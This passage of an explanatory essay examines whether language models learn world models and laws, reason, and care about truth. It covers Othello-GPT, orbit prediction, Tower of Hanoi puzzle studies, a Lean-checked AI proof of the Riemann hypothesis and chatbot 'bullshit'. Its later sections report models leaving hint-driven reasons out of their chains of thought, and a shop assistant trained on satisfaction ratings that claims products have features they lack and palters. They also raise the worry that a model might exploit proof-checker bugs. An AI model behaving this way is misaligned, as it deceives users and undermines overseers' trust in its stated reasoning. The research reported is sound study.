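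Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, gave ChatGPT Pro a harder problem. He simulated 30 years of observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet, told the model that they were measurements from a "nanocircuit", and asked it to find the simple, almost geometrical rule behind them. In 67 minutes the model considered combinations of circles, including one equivalent to planets circling the sun, but never proposed ellipses. When he told it that the orbits were ellipses, it judged that the data supported this. This was a single trial, and the model was not told that the data described planets, which Kepler knew. Panchekha concedes that he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were positions on a sphere.

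### A board inside a network

An earlier experiment gave more favourable evidence about what networks learn from prediction. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves, with one token for each square, and included neither the board nor the rules. The move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so it could not have relied on memorised games.

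Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board, while the same kind of probe misread 26% on an untrained network. To check that the network used this information, they altered its internal activity until the probe reported, for example, a black disc where there had been a white one. The predicted moves changed to fit the new board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that these too had learnt the layout of the board.

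Othello-GPT used its board to predict moves, but that doesn't show whether a network can use such a board for anything else. Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks on Othello and ran the inductive bias probe with boards in place of lily pads. They also set three new tasks that depend on the board: which colour has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. The table compares a transformer that had first been trained on Othello with one that had not.

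| First trained on Othello? | Respects boards | Distinguishes boards | More discs | Top or bottom | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% | 85.5% | 96.7% |
| Yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% | 96.5% | 99.6% |

Training on Othello did not improve results on the probe at all. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together different boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, as one might expect from a network first trained only to predict legal moves.

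The last three columns are harder to fit with this account. Training on Othello made the transformer much better at questions about the whole board, and knowing the legal moves would hardly be enough to count discs. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that, across five types of network, those with better probe scores also did better on these tasks. Even so, a poor probe score doesn't mean that a network has learnt nothing useful about the board. The probe assigns labels at random, and a network that tracks the board accurately might still give similar boards the same label.

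Knowing the state of a system is also different from knowing how it changes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this with a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. They started with a perfect description of the cart and pole, then added errors to the rule for predicting what happens next. A probe could still read the state perfectly, but the predictions and the cart's performance got worse.

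They also tested three systems that learn to control simple simulated machines. Some did well at their tasks despite poor internal predictions. The researchers then removed the parts of one system that had learnt from rewards, so that it had to plan using only its predictions. The versions trained on images did much worse on two of the three machines. These systems are not language models, but the experiments show why neither good performance nor a readable state proves that a system has learnt the right laws.

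### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure of Vafa's transformer on orbits to its tokens. Each of the 7,000 steps along an axis began training with its own random vector, so the network started with no information that step 3,000 was next to step 3,001. It had to learn how the positions were arranged from the data, and it learnt this poorly. The best linear estimate of position from the token vectors accounted for about 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to calculate when positions are represented this poorly.

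Using fewer, larger steps improves the map but makes positions less precise. Liu and colleagues instead dropped the tokens and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's group had tried this and found it worked worse than tokens. One reason may be that small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as input, until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learnt to recover from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than tokens for every amount of training data they tried.

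The network now predicted well, but it did so by fitting ellipses. When Liu and colleagues gave it up to 100 earlier positions, a linear probe could recover the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they gave it only two positions, the probe scored about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

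A standard approximation for calculating orbits helps to explain this. If **r** is the planet's position and **a** is its acceleration due to gravity, then after a short time Δ*t*

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*) Δ*t*²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, if the network can work out the pull. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. This works better when the positions are noisy, because the errors in many points tend to cancel out, while two noisy points give a poor estimate of the planet's speed. Liu and colleagues found that longer windows gave more accurate predictions. Training for accuracy therefore favoured Kepler's method whenever the window was long enough to use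 it.

The evidence that the network is Newtonian is weaker than the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board. Liu and colleagues did not alter the network's internal representation of the force to see whether its predictions changed, and they did not repeat Vafa's tests. A network that is given only two positions probably has to calculate something like the pull of the sun, but we don't know whether it could use that calculation in a new task.

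Their simulation was also simpler than Vafa's. The sun had the same mass in every orbit, so the network could learn how the force depends on distance but not how it depends on the sun's mass. In Vafa's simulations the star's mass varied, so the network would have needed at least three positions instead of two to determine how sharply the path was bending and predict the next position.

### Prediction or design

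These results are evidence that a network can learn a law by learning to predict. Both of Liu's networks learnt by predicting positions, and the length of the window determined which quantities the probes could recover most precisely.

But Liu and colleagues tried a window of two because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two positions, and they knew to look for force inside the network. A researcher who had never heard of Newton would probably have kept the longer window, since it predicted better. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network, by Pablo Lemos and colleagues, that did recover the law of gravity from orbital data, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. Using a short window assumes much less. Physicists often assume that what happens next depends on the present and not on the distant past, so a researcher could reasonably try a short window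 on an unknown system, though accuracy alone would not be a reason to prefer it.

These results come from small networks trained only on positions or moves. Language models train on text that states Newton's law, uses it to solve problems, and describes experiments in which people changed one thing to see how it affected another, so they don't have to rediscover gravity from orbits. They are more like the person who heard about the spilled coffee from a witness, except that their training text also contains answers to many of the what-if questions. To test whether a model can apply the law itself, researchers need to ask questions whose answers are not in that text. The problem with tokens may apply more directly, because language models also receive numbers as tokens, and Liu and colleagues suggest that any system trained on tokens could have similar difficulties.

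The objection predicted that a system could forecast orbits accurately and still get the force wrong, as Vafa's transformer did. But it does not predict which systems will fail this way, because it doesn't account for the choices of tokens, noise and window length that explain much of the transformer's failure.

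## The Tower of Hanoi, the Riemann hypothesis and the question of reasoning

The small networks that predicted orbits gave no reasons for their predictions. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and this often reads like a person working through a problem. Critics have two grounds for denying that this is reasoning. The first, the pattern-matching objection, is that models imitate solutions from their training data and so will fail on problems harder than those they have seen. This is a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it by giving models harder problems.

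The basing objection is one of principle. Suppose two jurors hear conclusive evidence against a defendant. The evidence convinces one of them, while the other votes to convict because she dislikes his face. Both reach the right verdict and have good reasons available, but only the first juror believes he is guilty because of those reasons. Philosophers call this link between a belief and its reasons the basing relation. A critic can say that reasoning requires it, and that a model could be right every time without it.

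### Four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the rules stay the same. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this and three other puzzles to test reasoning models. Several of them had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. The team wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps and check move by move with a program.

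| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks to another peg | 2ᴺ − 1 moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *N* red and *N* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their *N* agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
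| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to *N* | About 30 blocks |

The reasoning models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all from early 2025 and since replaced. Each had 25 attempts at every size of every puzzle. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made it a failure. The researchers also ran versions of Claude and DeepSeek that did not write out long chains of thought. These versions did at least as well as the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium sizes, and both kinds scored zero on large ones.

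As the reasoning models approached the point of collapse, they wrote less, although they were mostly far below the length limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry them out, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that generalise and were poor at following exact steps.

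### Reasoning or typing

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. (He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and thinks it deserved to be first author.) His most damaging point was that the original study had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition that a puzzle with *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people has a solution only if *k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1. With a boat for three, the limit is therefore five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger cases in a revised version, but pointed out that most models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution does exist.

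Lawsen also argues that the models hit their output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek could produce. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models cut their answers short, and cites a replication in which one stopped "to avoid making this too long". That would explain unfinished lists but not illegal moves near the beginning, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

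Small errors also compound. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and one wrong token ruins the answer, it completes *T* tokens correctly with probability *p*ᵀ. Lawsen calculates that over 10,000 tokens, 99.99% accuracy per token gives a success rate below 37%, and 99.9% gives one below 0.005%. A person copying out a thousand moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, but the study has no human scores.

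A constant error rate does not quite fit the results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. If we read that as 95%, the same error rate per move would let it solve eight disks, which take 255 moves, about two times in three (0.95 to the power 255/31 is 0.66). It solved almost none. It also sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, but failed before the fiftieth with twelve. Something about the larger puzzles made each move harder, possibly the need to keep track of more disks in a longer text. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists limited working memory among the basic weaknesses of language models.

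The finding about the algorithm is weaker evidence than it seems. The method for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise that was almost certainly in the models' training data, so including it in the prompt added little new information. Shojaee and colleagues answer this criticism with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the algorithm they supplied for it is a search that tries every possible move in turn and backs up from dead ends, which can take far more steps than the 24 moves of the solution. Failing to finish such a search without running code doesn't show that a model can't follow instructions.

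Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is reasonable for this puzzle, but it also means that neither test gives much evidence of whether a model could work out the method for itself.

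### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) treated the accumulation of errors as an engineering problem. The researchers used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and split the task so that each call to a model had to supply only one move. Several calls answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer once it was *k* votes ahead of any other. It also discarded responses that showed signs of being unreliable. The system completed all the moves without a mistake.

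A simplified calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose that each call is right 99% of the time, that the calls err independently, and that all wrong answers are the same. The chance that the wrong answer wins a vote is then

1 / (1 + (0.99/0.01)ᵏ)

Without voting, a run of a million moves has almost no chance of success. A lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%, though the 99% is invented for illustration. Errors in real calls are not independent, since the same model may get the same position wrong every time. This is one reason to discard suspicious responses as well as count votes.

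People designed the division into single moves, so the run does not show that a model would have thought of it. The run's success belongs to what an earlier section called a distributed system, and the researchers say that a model's reliability over many unaided steps is fundamentally limited. But if models could only copy solutions of a familiar length, dividing the problem would not have helped with the 900,000th move, which hardly anyone can have written down. The model calls could find the right move in unfamiliar positions. The difficulty in the Apple study seems to have been doing this hundreds of times in a row within one text.

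### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder test of the pattern-matching objection, because an open problem has no solution to imitate. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said AI could not yet make progress on the problem, and guessed that people and AI together might do so around 2050. Five weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof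 he had found with Claude.

It was the largest of many such results. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts 13 famous open problems solved during the year, all with AI. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved a year, none with AI. In her account, the mathematician frames the question and steers the systems, which pick a line of attack, divide it into intermediate results and try to prove each one, often making many attempts at once while some agents oversee the rest.

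Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. Pagel insists that nobody could solve these problems by brute force. Both may be right, since a search through proofs is hopeless unless something proposes steps worth trying. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models collapse on whatever lies beyond their training examples. A defender of that idea can say that Claude recombined known techniques, though most human proofs do too. As far as mathematicians can tell, this proof did not need a new kind of mathematics.

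### Checking a proof without understanding it

Alpöge's proof consists of 175,187 files of computer code, about 17 million lines in all. Nobody has read the whole proof. Mathematicians accept it because it is written in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs.

Such checking is possible because David Hilbert defined proof about a hundred years ago without reference to understanding. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives Hilbert's definition, in which a proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements of the form Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. If the list already contains "12 is divisible by 4" and "12 is divisible by 4 ⇒ 12 is even", it may continue with "12 is even". Searle's man in the Chinese room could check this step in a language he can't read, because he would only have to see that the right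 strings of symbols occur earlier in the list.

Lean uses a different logical system, called type theory, but works in a similar way. A small program at its centre, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. This makes proof checking an unusually good remedy for unreliable reasoning, because checking requires no insight and the result doesn't depend on whether a professor wrote the proof or a model guessed it.

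Until recently, the remedy took too much work for most uses. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people around 20 years of work in total. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

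Someone still has to understand the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a short piece of code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of it, but a similar slip could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would accept a proof of that. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

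The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it long before there was a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers by different programmers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one checker took less than 28 minutes.

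Checkers can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that discoveries of such bugs spiked briefly in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. This raised the worry that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though he has not seen one do this unless someone asked it to. In response, he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's code.

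### What people want from a proof

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, see this as a reason to withhold the word "proof". They observe that proofs have traditionally been intelligible, containing ideas that a mathematician can grasp, and shareable, so that experts can discuss and build on them. Readers of such a proof don't have to take anyone's word that the theorem is true, because in principle they can check the proof themselves.

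De Toffoli and Duede know that this is an ideal. They say that ordinary published proofs have gaps, tacit assumptions and quite a few small mistakes, and that mathematicians trust one another about areas outside their own. They also accept the usual explanation for why such proofs still establish their conclusions, that one could in principle turn them into formal proofs. They suggest that the flood of formal proofs from AI should lead mathematicians to reconsider whether a formal proof was ever the ideal.

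They have a good case that people gain more from reading a proof. A mathematician who reads one may learn a method that works elsewhere, while one who reads a report from Lean learns a single fact. A very large formal proof also does less than it seems to free people from relying on others' word. Xena reports that an ordinary computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Someone without such a machine has to take another person's word for the result, though the people who can run the check work for many different institutions and don't have to trust Anthropic.

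None of this makes the Riemann hypothesis any less certain. Mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all their conclusions now hold. Anyone who reserves "proof" for arguments that people can follow needs another word for what Alpöge released, but it still rules out a nontrivial zero off the critical line. Idrissi, a mathematician who cares most about why things are true, seems to get the balance right in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He says that knowing a statement is true has value, sometimes enormous value, even if the proof does not enlighten him, but that the work isn't done until someone understands it.

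The proof's unintelligibility may also be temporary. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages, which in practice is no easier to read. But five days after the release, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the short version and is writing a guide to the original in the style of an ordinary paper. His 265-page draft still assumes 13 of the steps, so it will be some time before anyone can say what the main idea is.

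### Whether the stated reasons moved the answer

A checked proof shows that its steps support its conclusion, but not that Claude accepted the conclusion because of those steps. The theorem is proved either way. In most uses of a language model there is no proof checker, and a doctor or programmer looks at the chain of thought to decide whether to trust the answer. If something else produced the answer, they are evaluating reasoning that the model didn't use to reach it.

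Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model then switched to that option, the hint had presumably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models justified the answer on other grounds. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not simply being brief.

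A stated reason can also have too little effect on a model's decision. The poker agent and the cancer-care models in the section on applying concepts, both from 2026 studies, sometimes wrote down reasons for the right decision and then made a different one.

Despite these results, the written steps can contribute to the answer. As an earlier section explained, a transformer can't solve some problems in a single pass, and it succeeds on these only if it can use what it has already written. On the questions with hints, however, the model could arrive at the suggested option without writing anything down. A chain of thought may therefore be a poor guide to why a model chose an answer on an easy question and a much better one on a hard calculation. People, too, often give sensible reasons for choices that something else caused.

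Even if a model passed all these experiments, some defenders of the basing objection would not be satisfied, because a reason can cause a belief in the wrong way. If a student reads a valid argument, panics at its difficulty and blurts out the correct conclusion, the argument caused her answer but she did not reason from it. Some philosophers think the right kind of causal connection is enough for reasoning, and researchers could look for that inside a network by changing a represented reason and seeing whether the conclusion changes to match. Others also require the thinker to regard the reason as a good one. If the thinker must do so consciously, experiments on the network's outputs will not settle whether it reasons.

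In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the objection for one kind of reasoning, inference to the best explanation. Someone who finds a laptop missing and footprints by the window may consider that a friend borrowed it, then notice the broken lock and conclude that a burglar took it. This kind of reasoning involves coming up with explanations and weighing them against the evidence. Floridi and colleagues say that a language model seems to do only the first. It produces plausible explanations because its training text is full of explanations, but it cannot test them against the world. On their account, asking a model to think step by step makes it write in a style associated with correct answers in its training data, without any actual deduction.

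Their point about testing matters to anyone who asks a model on its own what caused a symptom or a crash. But they set aside systems that can check their own answers, saying that the need for such additions "only proves the point". A detective who isn't allowed to examine the lock can't weigh the explanations well either, but that doesn't show she can't reason. They also describe the model's process as random sampling driven by correlations, without any model of the world. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim about world models, because it represented the board and used that representation to choose moves.

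An example from Floridi and colleagues suggests that randomness does little to settle whether a model reasons. Jones wears a suit on exactly the days when his morning coin toss lands heads. His coworkers see random behaviour, while someone who knows about the coin sees a strict rule. Whether a process counts as random depends on the level at which one describes it, and similarly, a process that samples tokens at one level could weigh evidence at another. Floridi and colleagues would need to show that it doesn't. The mere appearance of reasoning might explain a plausible story about footprints, but it is a much less likely explanation of a proof in which every step is valid.

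### Sixteen philosophers and a moving boundary

When models improve, critics can devalue what the models have achieved instead of thinking better of the models. Yibo Meng and colleagues saw something like this in a three-year study of 16 philosophy scholars, which Weinberg (2026) describes in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*. In interviews, the scholars at first resisted generative AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally developed a criticism based on understanding, embodiment and responsibility. Over this time, their opinion of its formal competence rose, but they also narrowed what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking.

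The scholars also rated philosophical answers without knowing who or what had written them, and they credited AI with forms of originality that people usually associate with human philosophers. Meng and colleagues call the mismatch "a failure of expectation calibration", meaning that the scholars did not adjust their beliefs about AI to fit their own assessments of its work. Weinberg mentions the cynical reading, that the scholars were changing their criteria to exclude AI, and the study's kinder one, that AI prompted them to work out what they value in philosophy. He suspects both are partly true.

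The two results do not contradict each other. One can find a text original and still deny that its author was doing philosophy, just as one can accept Alpöge's proof without thinking that Claude understands prime numbers. Whether the new boundary is an evasion depends on what the scholars said before. Anyone who used to deny that a machine could be original, then switched to an objection about embodiment after rating its work as original, has abandoned a prediction and should admit it. But scholars who always cared more about the thinker than the text have only clarified their position. The published summary doesn't separate the 16 scholars into these groups, and it would be hard to generalise from so few.

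There is better evidence of clarification in mathematics. Idrissi points out that William Thurston was already asking in 1994 how mathematicians advance human understanding, and did not treat proving theorems as their only work. De Toffoli and Duede's concern for intelligible proofs belongs to that tradition, so it isn't just a fallback. But both this concern and the philosophers' tighter boundary set a standard that depends on the thinker and not on the quality of the work, so their defenders can no longer cite a model's mistakes, such as a botched Tower of Hanoi, as support.

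The pattern-matching objection predicted that the models of early 2025 would fail on longer puzzles, but not that splitting the task into single moves would fix this. The mathematics of 2026 is also strong evidence against its general claim about hard problems. The basing objection is irrelevant to the puzzle failures. It comes closer to describing the cases where a model didn't mention a hint, since the model's stated reasons were not what changed its answer, but it doesn't predict when that will happen.

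## The charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth

The previous section described some models that chose an answer because of a hint and then gave other reasons for it. Some philosophers make the broader charge that chatbots have no regard for truth in anything they write, including their true statements. They call this bullshit, a technical term in philosophy since Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986).

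### Liars and bullshitters

A bullshitter, as Frankfurt uses the word, doesn't care what the truth is, whereas a liar has to keep track of it in order to hide it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people make this town the wonderful place it is. He doesn't know whether that is true, since the town may owe everything to its natural resources, and he doesn't care whether anyone believes it. He only wants his audience to think he is sincere. Frankfurt, quoted in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, says that a bullshitter may not deceive us about the facts or about his beliefs, but always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

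Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They distinguish hard bullshit, which includes an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth.

"ChatGPT is Bullshit" firmly concludes that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for its truth. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say anything true. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its makers designed it to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. Such text will often be true because people often write true things, but a good bullshitter's claims are often true as well.

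"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about whether chatbots produce hard bullshit. Training selects a chatbot for how well it imitates a human speaker, and some philosophers think such selection can give a system something like aims. If so, a chatbot aims to pass for someone with beliefs and purposes of its own, which misleads people about what it is doing.

This reasoning can also count against them. If selection can give a system aims, then training with automatic checks on its answers should give it the aim of being right, at least in mathematics and programming. Their description of the design fits pretraining much better than it fits the training of reasoning models.

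### Indifference without a speaker

A more basic worry is that indifference seems to be a state of mind, and a chatbot may not have states of mind. Hicks, Humphries and Slater answer that indifference can simply be a lack of concern. A rock also lacks concern, but unlike a chatbot, it doesn't produce text that looks like assertions.

Fisher thinks this only moves the problem. A bullshitter has to say something, and on the usual view, saying something requires the right intentions. Wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. She therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" without reference to mental states. A system engages in it when it responds to a request for facts with a statement it has not assessed for truth.

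On this definition, a chatbot can stop bullshitting by checking a draft against outside sources before showing it to the user, or by passing a calculation to a program that does arithmetic. The answer may still be false, for example if the sources are poor, just as an honest person can repeat a newspaper's mistake.

Fisher's own example shows how hard it is to tell from a system's answers whether it has checked anything. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, an incident she had never heard of. It replied with a detailed story set in the summer of 1992. In November it answered the same question by saying it knew of no such incident. ChatGPT seemed to her to have begun checking its answers, but she adds in a footnote that other users were still getting false stories. One answer from each month is also too small a sample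 to show a change.

She also assumes that ordinary next-token prediction involves no assessment of truth, but there is evidence against this. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Such a model has information about which statements are likely to be true. If that information affects what the model writes, the model has in some sense assessed the truth of its statements without consulting anything else.

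### Is "hallucination" a worse word?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater want people to stop calling chatbots' false statements hallucinations. A person who hallucinates seems to perceive something that isn't there, while a chatbot that works only with text perceives nothing. The word also suggests a temporary malfunction, but the same process produces true and false answers. Their practical objection is that if the trouble were faulty perception, connecting the model to real sources should fix it, and they wrote that attempts to fix it this way had failed.

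The complaints about perception and malfunction are fair, but the practical complaint overstates the evidence. Müller and colleagues report that retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, measurably reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it.

"Bullshit" is also a poor label for an error. On their account, a chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right, so the word doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. "Hallucination" at least applies only to the false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) keep that term but note that the errors differ fundamentally from human hallucinations.

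### A shop assistant that learns to please

To measure indifference, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compare what a model tells a user with how it answers a multiple-choice question about the same fact. The probability *p* that it gives to a statement in the multiple-choice question is what they call its internal belief. Its claim *y* is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

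BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims. Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that the first and last are true and the middle two false, *r* is 0 and the index is 1. A systematic liar who reversed every belief would have an *r* of −0.99 and an index of 0.01. This fits Frankfurt's view that liars, unlike bullshitters, keep track of the truth.

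The "belief" is also an answer from the model, given in a different format, so the index measures how well two kinds of answer agree. Someone who denies that models have beliefs can still accept the index as a measure of that agreement.

Liang and colleagues used the index to study training on ratings. In their simulated shop, an assistant knew the features of three products and the customer saw only the prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers varied whether the cheapest product had it, lacked it, or came with no information about it. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

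| What the assistant's information said | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 76.5 | 94.5 | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 22.3 | 79.1 | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Product lacks the feature | 18.8 | 70.9 | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had mainly become less likely to report their information about the products faithfully, rather than less accurate in that information.

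The training also encouraged paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An adviser palters by saying that a fund has had strong returns and leaving out its high risks. Paltering increased by 57.8% in the shop and also became more harmful. In a statistical model of how well customers' choices served them, its estimated effect went from −0.49 to −0.89, while the effect of unsupported claims stayed at a little over −0.5. Meanwhile, more than 80% of the assistant's responses got the highest satisfaction rating after training.

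The figures for paltering are less certain than those in the table. Another model, o3-mini, did the labelling, and when people labelled a sample, their agreement was barely better than chance (between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The increase was also much smaller outside the shop, at 7.9% on 2,400 scenarios with many kinds of assistant and 4.1% on political questions.

When Liang and colleagues asked several models from 2024 and early 2025 to write out a chain of thought before answering, empty rhetoric and paltering became more common. For GPT-4o-mini, the increases were 20.9% and 11.5%. Most models used fewer vague qualifiers such as "studies suggest", and the effect on unsupported claims varied from model to model. But in some of the scenarios, the model's task was to sell something, such as a used car with engine trouble. Reasoning about those instructions may make a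 model better at selling, so the results are weak evidence that reasoning makes models less truthful in general.

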